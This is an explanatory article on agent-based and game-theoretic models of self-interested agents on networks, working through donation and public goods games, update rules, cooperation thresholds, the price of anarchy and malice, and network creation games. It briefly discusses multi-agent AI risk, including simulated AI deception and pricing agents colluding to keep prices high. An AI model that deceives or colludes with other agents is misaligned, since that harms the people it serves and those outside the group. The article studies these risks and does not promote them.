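# Agent-based models of self-interested agents in networks, and what they show about AI

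## How such a model is built and why AI researchers use it

An agent-based model simulates many agents that each follow a decision rule, and a computer works out how their interactions affect the group. The agents may stand for people, firms, animals or pieces of software. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published one of the earliest examples, a model of how neighbourhoods segregate, which he built with coins and graph paper. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a computer tournament in which strategies for cooperating and cheating played against one another.

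Much of the work since then concerns social dilemmas, games in which each agent gains from an action that leaves the group worse off if everyone takes it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, give the example of villagers who share a forest. Each villager profits from felling one more tree, but if they all do, the forest degrades and everyone loses. Researchers can use an agent-based model to study when this happens among agents who interact only with their neighbours and change their behaviour over time.

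### The five parts

The model consists of agents, a network, a game, payoffs and an update rule. Each agent has a strategy, often just "cooperate" or "defect". The network determines which agents interact. The game lists the possible moves, and the payoffs assign a number to every combination of moves. The update rule sets how an agent changes its strategy between rounds.

*Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) uses a model with all five. It has 900 agents, one at each node of a network. An agent can deceive, tell the truth, or tell the truth and also give up some payoff to check what others claim. A table gives the payoff for every pairing, and an agent's total is the sum of its payoffs with its neighbours. Agents tend to copy those with higher totals.

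The pattern of links, or topology, is usually one of a few standard shapes. In a ring, each agent links to the agents on either side. A lattice is a regular grid. Song and colleagues use a square one that wraps round at the edges, so every agent has four neighbours. A random network links every pair of agents with the same probability. To make a small-world network, the modeller starts from a ring or lattice and redirects a few links to distant agents, which leaves most links local but puts every agent within a few steps of every other. In a scale-free network, most agents have few links and a handful, the hubs, have very many. Modellers usually build one by adding agents one at a time, with each new agent more likely to link to agents that already have many links. In a star, one agent sits at the centre and all the others link only to it. In a complete network, every agent links to every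 other, so the population is well mixed and topology plays no part.

An agent's degree, written k, is the number of neighbours it has. It is 2 on a ring, 4 on the square lattice and 899 in a complete network of 900 agents.

### Two games, worked out for one agent

In the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost c for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives a larger benefit b. A defector pays nothing but still receives b from each neighbour who cooperates.

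Cooperator's payoff = b × (number of cooperating neighbours) − c × k

Defector's payoff = b × (number of cooperating neighbours)

In one example, five agents, A to E, sit in a row on a long ring, with b = 3 and c = 1. D defects and the other four cooperate. C receives 3 from B and gives up 1 for each of its two neighbours, so it earns 3 − 2 = 1. If C defected, it would earn 3, but B and D would each lose 3. C would gain 2, and the group's total payoff would fall by 4.

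Between any two players, the donation game is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. Two cooperators earn 2 each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator loses 1. These payoffs meet all the conditions for a social dilemma in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), which requires either greed (exploiting a cooperator pays better than cooperating with it) or fear (defecting against a defector pays better than cooperating with it), and the donation game has both.

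In the public goods game agents pay into a common pot. The modeller multiplies the pot by a factor r and splits it equally among all members of the group, including those who paid nothing. On a network each agent hosts one such game for itself and its neighbours, so an agent with k neighbours plays k + 1 games at once, as *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026) sets out. For each game:

Payoff = r × c × (number of contributors) ÷ (size of the group) − c if the agent contributed

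The same five agents now play this game with r = 2 and c = 1. C takes part in three groups of three. In B's group, A, B and C all contribute, so C gets 2 × 3 ÷ 3 − 1 = 1. In C's own group, only B and C contribute, so C gets 2 × 2 ÷ 3 − 1, or about 0.33. In D's group, C and E contribute, and C again gets 0.33. The total is 1.67. If C contributed nothing, it would get 1.33, 0.67 and 0.67, a total of 2.67. Each unit C contributes grows to 2, but C gets back only a third of that. An agent therefore earns more by free-riding as long as r is smaller than the number of agents in the group.

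In a network with hubs, the modeller must also decide how much a hub contributes to each game. A hub with 50 neighbours plays 51 games, and it can either contribute the full amount to each or divide one contribution among them. The review *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020) reports that scale-free networks favour cooperation much more strongly when the contribution is divided.

### One round, step by step

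Before the first round, the modeller builds the network and gives every agent a strategy at random. The computer then repeats the steps below, which follow the procedure of Song and colleagues. The donation game and agents A to E are added for illustration.

1. The computer picks an agent at random, say C.
2. With a probability of 1 in 100,000, C switches to a random strategy. This "mutation" keeps the population from freezing once everyone does the same thing.
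3. Failing that, the computer picks one of C's neighbours for comparison, say D.
4. It adds up both payoffs. C earns 1. D, a defector between two cooperators, earns 6.
5. C copies D's strategy with a probability that depends on the gap between them.

That probability comes from the Fermi rule, which physicists borrowed from statistical mechanics:

Probability that C copies D = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[(C's payoff − D's payoff) ÷ K])

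K is the noise level. When two agents have equal payoffs, the probability that one copies the other is one half. The deception model uses K = 0.1, so an agent almost certainly copies another whose payoff is 5 higher. With K = 5, it would do so 73% of the time.

If C switches, it earns 3, D's earnings fall from 6 to 3, and B's fall from 4 to 1. B now earns less than C and may well copy it. But B earned 4 when both its neighbours cooperated, because cooperators do well next to other cooperators. When cooperation survives for this reason, modellers call it network reciprocity.

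A sweep consists of 900 such updates, so each agent gets one turn per sweep on average. Song and colleagues run each simulation for 100,000 sweeps, record the strategies over the last 5,000, and average the results of 20 runs.

Other models keep the loop but change the rule for updating strategies. *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012) lists a deterministic alternative, in which an agent adopts the strategy of the highest earner in its neighbourhood, itself included. In the simulations in *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games* (Szabó and Szolnoki, 2011), a player compares its current move with the other one instead of copying a neighbour. It tends to choose the move with the better score, which can include its neighbours' income as well as its own. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis,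 Du and colleagues, 2025) replaces copying with reinforcement learning, so each agent learns by trial and error what brings it reward.

A language model can also make the decision. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), each node holds either a random chooser or a language model prompted to maximise its own earnings. The model picks GREEN or BROWN. Against a GREEN neighbour, GREEN earns 7 and BROWN earns 10; against a BROWN neighbour, either choice earns nothing. BROWN is the choice to defect, though the prompt labels it with a colour.

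Each of these choices can affect the results. The review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) warns that it is very risky to apply a conclusion to a different kind of game, basic topology or update rule from the one that produced it.

### Two meanings of "mixed objectives"

"Mixed objectives" can mean that an agent cares partly about its own payoff and partly about the group's, or that the members of a population want different things. These meanings are easy to confuse, but they require different models.

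For a single agent, the usual device is a weight w between 0 and 1:

u = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × group average

The agent picks the move with the higher u. In a two-player donation game, again with b = 3 and c = 1, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 3, so their average payoff rises by 1. Cooperating therefore changes u by −(1 − w) + w, or 2w − 1, whatever the other player does.

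| w | Change in u from cooperating | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | defect |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | defect |
| 0.5 | 0 | either |
| 0.75 | +0.5 | cooperate |
| 1 | +1 | cooperate |

So as w rises, behaviour changes abruptly at w = 0.5. Willis and colleagues reach the same threshold in their 2023 paper with a contract in which each player keeps a share of its own reward and gives the rest to the other player. With these payoffs, both players cooperate once they keep less than three quarters. Keeping three quarters is equivalent to w = 0.5, because putting half the weight on the two players' average reward puts a quarter on the other player's reward.

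Whether an agent cooperates depends heavily on who counts as "the group". On the ring, if the group is C and its two neighbours, cooperating costs C 2 and gives the neighbours 6 between them. This raises the group's average by 1.33, so C cooperates only if w exceeds 0.6. If the group is a whole ring of 900 agents, one agent's cooperation barely raises the average, and w must exceed about 0.998. An agent with w = 0.9 would therefore cooperate under the narrow definition but defect under the wide one. Willis and colleagues find something similar in a three-player game where each player's cooperation helps only one other. Players who must share equally with both others can keep at most three fifths of their reward before cooperation breaks down, while those who share only with the player whose choice affects them can keep up to three quarters.

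Szabó and Szolnoki put agents with such weights on a square lattice. When players cared only about their own income, defectors took over throughout the prisoner's dilemma. When players gave equal weight to their own and their partner's income, defectors no longer took over. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a working AI system that used the same formula. In OpenAI's five-player team for the video game Dota 2, a setting named "team spirit" mixed each player's own reward with the team average. At zero, each player received reward only for its own actions, and at one, the five split all rewards equally.

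In a population with mixed objectives, each agent may still have a simple aim. A selfish agent takes whatever action gives it the highest payoff and harms others only as a by-product, so changing the payoffs can stop the harm. A cooperative agent gives the group's payoff a high weight, or cooperates whatever the payoffs. A hostile agent aims to exploit or damage others. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), for instance, models AI-assisted attackers and the AI-assisted defenders they face. Modellers sometimes add a committed minority of agents who always take the same action, whatever the others do. Song and colleagues fix some agents permanently as truth-tellers or as investigators. Neighbours can copy these agents, but they never copy anyone. A committed hostile agent is harder to deal with than a selfish one, because no reward or penalty changes what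 it does.

One model can also combine the two meanings. In *Competition between self- and other-regarding preferences in resolving social dilemmas* (2024), some agents consider only their own payoff, while others also consider their neighbours'. An agent that copies a neighbour adopts both its move and its preference, so concern for others can spread or die out as any other strategy can.

### What counts as misbehaviour

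Misbehaviour in these models is any act the modeller defines as harmful to the group or against its rules. It is usually one of the agents' possible strategies, and the modeller measures it as the fraction of agents using that strategy once the population has settled into its long-run pattern.

In their deception model, Song and colleagues describe a deceiver as someone who passes on information meant to make others believe false things. But the simulated agents don't pass on any information, and "deceive" is just a row in a payoff table. With the settings behind the main results, a deceiver gains 0.1 against a truth-teller and loses 0.15 against an investigator, while an investigator, whose checks reduce its payoff, loses 0.25 against a truth-teller. Each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors. The simulation would produce the same figures if the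 rows had different names. Whether those figures apply to deception depends on whether the payoffs resemble those of real deceivers, which can't be established by running the simulation more times.

Learning agents may have no strategy to label in advance, so the modeller scores their conduct afterwards. Willis and colleagues, in the 2025 study, compare a group's total reward with what it earns when every agent works for the team. In one of their games, agents pick apples that grow back only while some remain in the patch. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches and everyone ended up worse off, although nobody had programmed the agents to overharvest. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) instead uses an aggressiveness score, and the central agents of its star and wheel networks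 were among the least aggressive. A count of defectors, a loss of total reward and an aggressiveness score may not all rise together, so a claim that misbehaviour "rose" means little unless the measure is specified.

### Why AI researchers took the method up

Most methods for making AI safe deal with one system at a time. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) object that this rests on the assumption that very general AI will arrive as a single system. They think it could first appear in a network of narrower agents that divide work among themselves, in which case developers would have to govern the network as well as test the individual agents. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, also notes growing attention to the risks of multi-agent behaviour.

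An AI agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation it works for, and agents with different principals now deal with one another. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) wrote that groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare in February 2025, but they could already point to agents that traded million-dollar assets. Their central argument is that an agent can serve its own principal faithfully and still come into conflict with another agent, because the principals' interests diverge. Such a conflict is a social dilemma in which the players are AI agents.

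Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a group of agents can fail. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to act together. In a small experiment, they trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Conflict happens when agents whose goals differ but partly overlap reach an outcome even though another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Social dilemmas are conflicts of this kind, and AI researchers usually call such settings "mixed-motive". Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as when pricing agents that should compete keep prices high together.

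They add seven risk factors that can bring these failures about:

- information asymmetries: agents hold private information, which leaves room for deception and failed bargains;
- network effects: a small change in the agents or their links alters the behaviour of the whole network;
- selection pressures: training, and the choices of developers and users, favour undesirable traits;
- destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops;
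- commitment and trust: agents cannot make credible promises, or bind themselves to threats;
- emergent agency: the group acquires goals or abilities that no member has;
- multi-agent security: attackers find openings that a single system would not offer.

Hammond and colleagues recommend agent-based simulations for studying two problems, network effects and selection pressures. To illustrate network effects, they had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions that the model could answer from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is an old model and a chain of rewrites is the simplest kind of network, so these figures should not be applied to current systems, but a test of a single rewrite would have missed most of the loss. Selection acts on AI systems partly through people, who drop models that perform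 badly and make more use of those that perform well. An agent-based model can represent this process crudely with a rule that agents copy neighbours with higher payoffs, and a modeller can vary the rule or the network to see how the results change.

A simulation must resemble the world closely enough to predict something and stay simple enough to analyse, and filling a large one with the most advanced language models would cost too much. Most studies therefore use toy models, which are too simplified to represent any particular real system in detail. This raises doubts about their external validity, the degree to which a finding holds outside the setting where the researcher obtained it. For example, the committed "AI agents" in Song and colleagues' simulation differ from the other agents only in never changing their strategy. They do not reason better, remember more or check claims more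 accurately.

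## What can be proved about self-interest on a network

A simulation covers only the settings somebody has run. For the simplest models, mathematicians can work out the result for every benefit and cost, and sometimes for every network. But these results hold only under their assumptions, and a small change in one assumption can reverse them.

### When cooperation spreads

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied the donation game on networks where every agent has k neighbours. They found that selection favours cooperation when

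b/c > k

so the benefit of cooperating, divided by its cost, must exceed the number of neighbours. "Favours" has a precise meaning here. Put one cooperator at a random place among N − 1 defectors. If payoffs made no difference, its strategy would still take over the whole population with probability 1/N, by luck alone. Selection favours cooperation if the probability is higher than that.

The rule assumes death-birth updating. In each step a random agent dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. Among people or programs, "dying" can mean dropping a strategy and copying a neighbour's. Fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the strength of selection. The rule also assumes weak selection, meaning that w is close to zero, so payoffs change the odds only slightly.

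On a ring, where k = 2, anyone can check the result by hand. Let P, Q, R and S sit side by side, at a border between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors:

| Agent | Strategy | Payoff | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | cooperate | 2b − 2c | 4 |
| Q | cooperate | b − 2c | 1 |
| R | defect | b | 3 |
| S | defect | 0 | 0 |

The border moves only when Q or R dies. If R dies, Q and S compete for its place, and Q's payoff is higher by b − 2c. If Q dies, P and R compete, and P's payoff is higher by the same amount. Cooperators therefore have the advantage in both contests when b/c exceeds 2. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.01, a cooperator wins about 50.25% of these contests, a small advantage that recurs every time an agent at the border dies.

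R earns more than Q throughout, but this doesn't affect the outcome because R and Q never compete for the same place. Under death-birth updating, agents compete with those two steps away, while cooperators help their immediate neighbours.

When agents have more than two neighbours, a cluster of cooperators can break into pieces, and the direct calculation fails. Ohtsuki and colleagues instead used an approximation that tracks pairs of neighbours and ignores larger patterns. When a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty place, each has k − 1 other neighbours. The approximation implies that the cooperator has, on average, one more cooperator among them than the defector has. It therefore receives b more and incurs a cost of ck, so its payoff exceeds the defector's by b − ck. On the square lattice, where k = 4, a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1 give the cooperator a payoff 1 lower than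 the defector's. At that cost, the lattice favours cooperation only if b exceeds 4, although a benefit of 3 is enough on a ring.

The approximation assumes that the population is much larger than k. For a smaller one, *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) gives terms from which an exact threshold follows:

threshold for b/c = (N − 2) ÷ (N/k − 2)

With 100 agents, the threshold is 2.04 on a ring, 4.26 on a square lattice and 12.25 when each agent has ten neighbours. It rises without limit as the number of neighbours approaches half the population. Above half, including on the complete network, the threshold is negative and no benefit is large enough.

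Ohtsuki and colleagues checked their rule with a million simulated runs for each setting, on networks of 100 and 500 agents. The rule held well on regular networks. It was less accurate on random and scale-free networks, with k as the average degree, because b/c had to exceed k but exceeding it was not always enough. They also proposed testing the rule on human players, and experimenters later did so in the laboratory.

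### The same game under another update rule

Birth-death updating reverses the order of events. An agent is first chosen to reproduce, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. The border on the ring now moves only when Q replaces R or R replaces Q. Q earns b − 2c and R, the defector, earns b, so R earns 2c more however large the benefit is. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that, under weak selection, birth-death updating never favours cooperation on any of the regular networks their approximation covers.

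Imitation updating falls between these two. A randomly chosen agent compares its payoff with its neighbours' and either keeps its strategy or copies one of theirs. A defector bordering cooperators gets a high payoff and so tends to keep defecting, which makes it harder for cooperation to spread.

| Update rule | Selection favours cooperation if | Ring (k = 2) | Square lattice (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
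| Death-birth | b/c > k | b/c > 2 | b/c > 4 |
| Imitation | b/c > k + 2 | b/c > 4 | b/c > 6 |
| Birth-death | never | never | never |

All three rules give almost the same dynamics in a well-mixed population, but the choice between them matters on a network. The Fermi rule, which many simulations use, is no safer, because on a ring it compares Q directly with R, and R always earns more.

Before applying the rule b/c > k to a population of AI agents, we therefore need to know how strategies spread in it. If an operator removes agents at random and fills each vacancy by copying from the better-performing neighbours, the process resembles death-birth updating. If the operator instead copies the best performers over randomly chosen neighbours, the process is birth-death updating, and the theorem predicts the opposite result.

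### A condition for any network

Real networks are rarely regular. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found an exact condition for any network under death-birth updating and weak selection:

threshold for b/c = t₂ ÷ (t₃ − t₁)

Here t₁ measures how different agents one step apart are, and t₂ and t₃ do the same for two and three steps. Each is calculated from a random walk of that many steps, which is more likely to start at a well-connected agent and moves to a random neighbour at each step. Two new walkers then set out, one from each end of this walk, and t₁, t₂ or t₃ is the average time until they meet. This is also the expected time during which the agents at the two ends have different strategies, because tracing where each agent got its strategy from is itself a random walk back towards a common source.

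The formula compares a cooperator with a rival two steps away. The cooperator always gives up c, while the rival does so only when it cooperates, and t₂ measures this disadvantage. The cooperator receives b from cooperating neighbours one step away. The rival's neighbours are three steps from the cooperator, so t₃ − t₁ measures how much more help the cooperator gets than the rival. On a ring of 100 agents, t₁ is 99, t₂ is 98 and t₃ is 147, which gives 98 ÷ 48, or 2.04 again.

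On a star, this advantage disappears. Two leaves competing for the centre both have the hub as their only neighbour, so they receive the same help. Then t₃ equals t₁, the threshold is infinite, and cooperation is never favoured. Small changes to the links can make the threshold finite. Linking the hubs of two large stars lowers it to 2.5, while linking a leaf of one to a leaf of the other lowers it to 3. Joining many large stars so that every hub links to every other hub lowers it to 1.5.

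Allen and colleagues also computed the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents. In 71% of them, selection could favour cooperation if the benefit was large enough. In the rest, the threshold was negative or, rarely, infinite. A negative threshold means that selection can favour spite, in which an agent lowers its own payoff to harm a neighbour. The threshold generally rose with the average degree, but it varied a good deal among networks with the same average. Some networks of six agents have the same list of degrees but different thresholds.

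Strong ties between pairs help cooperation most. Suppose each agent has five links, one of them to a partner. If all five count equally, b/c must exceed 5 in a large population. If the partner's link counts ten times as much as each other link, b/c need only exceed 1.88. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, express this as an "effective degree", the number of neighbours an agent effectively has once its links are weighted, since an agent with many contacts may depend on only one or two of them.

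The formula assumes that each agent's fitness depends on its average payoff per link, so a hub gains nothing from having more interactions. The formula is exact only under weak selection, though simulations agreed with it closely when cooperating reduced fitness by up to 2.5%. For strong selection, no efficient general method exists unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard turns out to be easy. The deception model of Song and colleagues, for example, simulates AI agents under strong selection and the Fermi rule, so neither formula predicts its results.

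Ranking networks by their thresholds can also mislead. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) points out that the threshold only partly describes how well a network supports cooperation. It is the benefit at which selection starts to favor cooperation, and it doesn't measure how much selection favors cooperation above that point. More recent papers use the same random walks to analyze other games. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) studies games whose payoffs change with what the players do, and *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) studies agents who judge their payoffs against those of others.

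### The price of anarchy

When agents choose their own strategies instead of inheriting or copying them, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs* (2023) defines the price of anarchy as the total cost of the worst such equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that the agents could achieve together.

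The standard illustration goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Two roads join the same two towns. The first always takes an hour. The second takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do and a full hour if all of them do. The second road is never slower than the first, so selfish drivers all take it, and everyone spends an hour. If a planner sends a share x down the second road, the average time is

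(1 − x) × 1 + x × x

which is lowest at x = ½. Half the drivers then take an hour, as before, and the other half take 30 minutes, for an average of ¾. The price of anarchy is 1 ÷ ¾, or 4/3. Nobody is worse off under the plan, but it is unstable, because any driver on the first road could save time by switching. A driver who switches slows down everyone already on the second road and has no reason to count that cost.

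### Selfish players and hostile ones

The price of anarchy assumes that every player is self-interested. Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006), in *When Selfish Meets Evil*, added players who want to do damage regardless of the harm to themselves. In their game, each computer on a grid can buy anti-virus software at a cost of 1 or go without. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected computer it can reach through other unprotected ones. An infected computer loses L. If the grid has n computers, an unprotected computer in a connected group of k unprotected computers has an expected loss of L × k/n, so it buys protection if k is greater than n/L.

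In a grid of 1,000 computers, with 10 columns of 100 and L = 10, the critical group size is 100. One equilibrium has every second column protected. The 500 protected computers pay 1 each, and the other 500 each expect to lose 10 × 100/1,000, which is also 1. The total is 1,000, the same as if everyone had bought the software. Protecting every third row would lower the total to about 463, because it cuts the grid into groups of 20 or fewer. But a protected computer could then drop its software, join a group of at most 41 and expect to lose no more than 0.41, so selfish owners would abandon the plan. Moscibroda and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy in this game grows with the cube root of n/L, so having eight times as many computers roughly doubles the relative waste.

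A hostile player claims to have the software but doesn't. One such player in a protected column joins the unprotected columns on either side into a group of 201, which doubles the expected loss of the 200 selfish computers there. Four hostile players, one in each protected column between two unprotected ones, connect all the unprotected computers. This raises the total cost to the selfish players from 1,000 to about 3,000, although only four computers in a thousand are hostile.

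Moscibroda and colleagues call this kind of ratio the price of malice: the cost of the worst equilibrium with hostile players, relative to the worst one with selfish players only. When the selfish players don't know about the h hostile ones, it grows in proportion to

1 + h²/L + h³/(sL)

where s is the number of selfish players. Once h reaches about half of L, it is simply proportional to L. Damage rises faster than the number of attackers at first, since each one joins groups that others have already enlarged.

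Taxes or payments can lower the price of anarchy, but often the only way to lower the price of malice is to keep hostile players out or limit the damage they do.

Selfish players can lose less when they know about the hostile ones. Suppose every selfish player knows how many hostile players there are, but not where, and plans for the worst possible placement. A player who still goes without protection must expect to lose at most 1 in that worst case, so its real expected loss is also at most 1. In the example, the selfish players' total loss, counting protection, would be at most 996, compared with about 3,000 when they are unaware. The total can even fall below that of an entirely selfish population, because frightened players protect themselves and so also shield their neighbours. Moscibroda and colleagues call this possible improvement the fear factor.

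The size of the benefit is less clear. They proved that it can be at most 48/√π, about 27, for any number of hostile players, and say only that the price of malice can "potentially" drop below 1. The benefit also depends on the players being extremely cautious. If they expected at least n/L hostile players, 100 in the example, everyone would buy protection, and the selfish players would again pay the full price of 1 each. More precise knowledge might well reduce the benefit, because players who knew roughly where the attackers were would have less reason to buy protection if they were not nearby.

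Hostile players can also keep a system from ever settling. In the same game, two of them can always do this by switching their protection on and off, if the other players respond to each change and don't realise what is happening. One hostile player is enough on some networks, but not on a complete network.

These results assume that players can work out the size of the unprotected group around them, which few computers on a large network could do. *The Evolutionary Price of Anarchy* (2019) therefore puts simple agents with only local information into the same virus game and lets their strategies evolve. *On the Windfall and Price of Friendship* (2011) keeps players who can make this calculation, but has them care about their friends' costs as well as their own.

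### Networks that agents build themselves

In the network creation game, which Fabrikant and colleagues introduced in 2003, agents start with no network. Each agent can buy links to others for α each, as Albers, Eilts and colleagues describe in *On Nash Equilibria for a Network Creation Game*. It tries to minimize the sum of what it spends and its distances to all the other agents, counted in steps. Any agent can use a link, no matter who paid for it.

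The shape of the network depends largely on α, the price of a link. If two agents are two steps apart, a direct link saves each of them one step. The buyer pays α and saves 1, while the pair together saves 2. A selfish agent therefore always buys such a link if α is below 1, and the group benefits from it as long as α is below 2. When α is below 1, every pair links up and the network is complete. *Anarchy is Free in Network Creation* gives the price of anarchy in this case as exactly 1, since the complete network also has the lowest total cost for the group.

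A star is also an equilibrium when α is at least 1. Its leaves are two steps apart, and none of them gains by paying 1 or more to save one step. For prices between 1 and 2 this is a social dilemma, because the complete network would cost the group less. With 100 agents and α = 1.5, the star costs the group 19,750 in total and the complete network 17,325. Above 2, the extra links cost the group more than they save, and the star is the cheapest network.

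Other equilibria exist, and mathematicians have spent two decades trying to establish how bad they can be. *One n Remains to Settle the Tree Conjecture* (2023) recounts that Fabrikant and colleagues proved an upper limit on the price of anarchy that grows with the square root of α. They also showed that an equilibrium that is a tree, meaning a network without closed loops, costs at most five times as much as a star. They conjectured that every equilibrium is a tree above some fixed price, which would cap the price of anarchy, but Albers and colleagues disproved this. The revised conjecture is that every equilibrium is a tree when α exceeds n, the number of agents. Àlvarez and Messegué (2018), in *On the Constant Price of Anarchy Conjecture*, proved that the price of anarchy stays below a fixed constant once α exceeds n by any fixed percentage. Earlier proofs had established a constant limit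 for prices well below n. Between these two ranges, the best limit they report still grows with n, though very slowly. So for most link prices, the total cost of a network built by selfish agents is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest possible cost, however many agents there are.

Agents who build a network one link at a time do not necessarily reach an equilibrium. Schneider and Kirkpatrick (2018), in *Selfish vs. Unselfish Optimization of Network Creation*, simulated 100 agents who could buy a link, drop one or swap one for another, with 100 runs for each link price α. Below α = 1 the complete network appeared, as the theory requires. At α = 2 the runs ended with anywhere between 99 and 917 links. At α = 10 the agents often built a network with three hubs, and at α = 20 they often built a star. Above about α = 100 they built trees of other shapes. When agents could swap links, selfish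 agents ended up about as close to one another as unselfish agents, who counted everyone's distances. When agents could only buy and drop links, the unselfish ones did better at high prices.

The formula of Allen and colleagues rules out cooperation in the donation game on both the complete network and the star, the two shapes that stand out in the theory. The results come from separate models, and agents in the creation game don't play the donation game, so together they only suggest that a network agents build to save on links and distance may be poor at sustaining cooperation.

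A designer may be able to steer which network self-interested agents form. In *Sufficient Conditions for Formation of a Network Topology by Self-interested Agents*, Dhamal and Narahari (2012) start from the network a planner wants and work out which costs and benefits would lead selfish agents to build it. In their model, agents join one at a time, and both sides must agree to a new link. Each agent pays to maintain its links, earns a benefit for connecting others who have no other route to each other, and pays an entry fee that rises with the number of links its first contact has. They derive conditions that guarantee a star, a complete network, or several stars with linked hubs. Cooperation can survive on the last of these. The star is also useful in the virus game, because protecting its hub is enough to stop an infection from spreading.

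### Players who are wrong about the game

Equilibrium theorems usually assume that everyone knows the game. *Game-to-Real Gap* (Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Each player has its own beliefs about the network and the payoffs, computes the Nash equilibrium of the game it believes in, and plays its own part of that equilibrium, without being able to revise its plan afterwards. The game-to-real gap is the player's actual cost minus the cost it predicted.

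They study games in which each player chooses how strongly to act. With a single number as the action, the cost is

½ × (own action)² − own action × (weighted sum of the others' actions + own shock)

A "shock" is an outside condition, such as the demand a firm faces. The weights form a matrix, P, which records how much each player's action raises or lowers the return on another player's action.

Ferguson and colleagues proved that however small the allowed difference between the players' beliefs, some network and some set of shocks make every player's gap as large as one likes. The same holds if the players agree on the shocks but differ slightly about the network.

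An example with two firms shows the mechanism. Each firm's investment raises the return on the other's by a weight p, and each has a shock of 1, but the first firm wrongly believes that the second's is 1.1. It therefore expects the second firm to invest more than it will, and invests too much itself. The gap is 0.14 when p = 0.5, about 5 when p = 0.9 and about 520 when p = 0.99. The first firm's error is the same each time, but extra investment by either firm leads the other to invest more, and as p approaches 1 this feedback amplifies the effect of the error without limit.

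Expected profits also rise in this example, so the shortfall stays below a tenth of the profit the firm predicted. With other shocks, it can be larger. If the second firm's true shock is −1 and the first firm believes it is −0.9, then at p = 0.99 the first firm expects a profit of about 15 but makes a loss of about 12.

A limit does exist once the network is fixed and everyone knows it. If no two players' beliefs about the shocks differ by more than δ, then a player's gap is at most

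δ × (size of the shocks it expects) × (total strength of its links) ÷ σ²

where σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix I − P. It measures how far the network is from runaway feedback, and for the two firms it is 1 − p. Moving p from 0.5 to 0.99 shrinks σ from 0.5 to 0.01 and makes the division by σ² alone 2,500 times less favourable. An engineer who wants predictable agents could therefore weaken the feedback between them as well as improve their information.

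Ferguson and colleagues also ran simulations on random networks with limited feedback. As players' beliefs diverged, results spread further on both sides of the prediction, so some players did better than they had expected. As disagreement grew, the typical player did slightly better if players disagreed only about the network, but tended to do worse if they also disagreed about the shocks.

Mistakes about the most central player do not always do the most harm. The usual measure of centrality here, Bonacich centrality, adds up all the direct and indirect routes from a player to the rest of the network. In a ten-player example, player 5 has the highest centrality, at 5.00, and player 3 has 3.75. If player 4 is wrong about the shock at player 5, it loses 3.111 against its prediction, but it loses 3.783 if it makes the same mistake about player 3.

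Centrality measures a player's influence on everyone, including players that player 4 has no dealings with, but player 4 loses money only when it misjudges what its own neighbours will do. If it is wrong about a shock, the error matters only to the extent that it expects the shock to change what those neighbours do, and the size of the loss depends on how strongly player 4 has acted. Ferguson and colleagues therefore propose a measure for each pair of players, based on how much their influence on the network overlaps. One small example is enough to refute the general claim that errors about the most central player cause the largest losses, though it can't show how often the two measures disagree. A player that can check only one of its assumptions may learn more by checking a less central player whose shocks affect the same neighbours.

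## How topology, costs and rewards decide the outcome of simulations

Simulations depend on their assumptions as much as theorems do, as an example with five agents shows. The agents play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. In every round, each agent compares its earnings with its neighbours' and adopts the strategy of whoever earned the most. All five update at the same time. One agent starts as a defector and the other four start as cooperators.

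Five agents, A to E, are on a closed ring, and D is the only defector. As on the long ring described earlier, D earns 6, its neighbours C and E earn 1 each, and A and B, which have two cooperating neighbours, earn 4 each. C and E copy D because it earned more than their other neighbours. In the next round C and E earn 3 each while A and B earn only 1 each, so A and B also defect, and after two rounds no agent cooperates.

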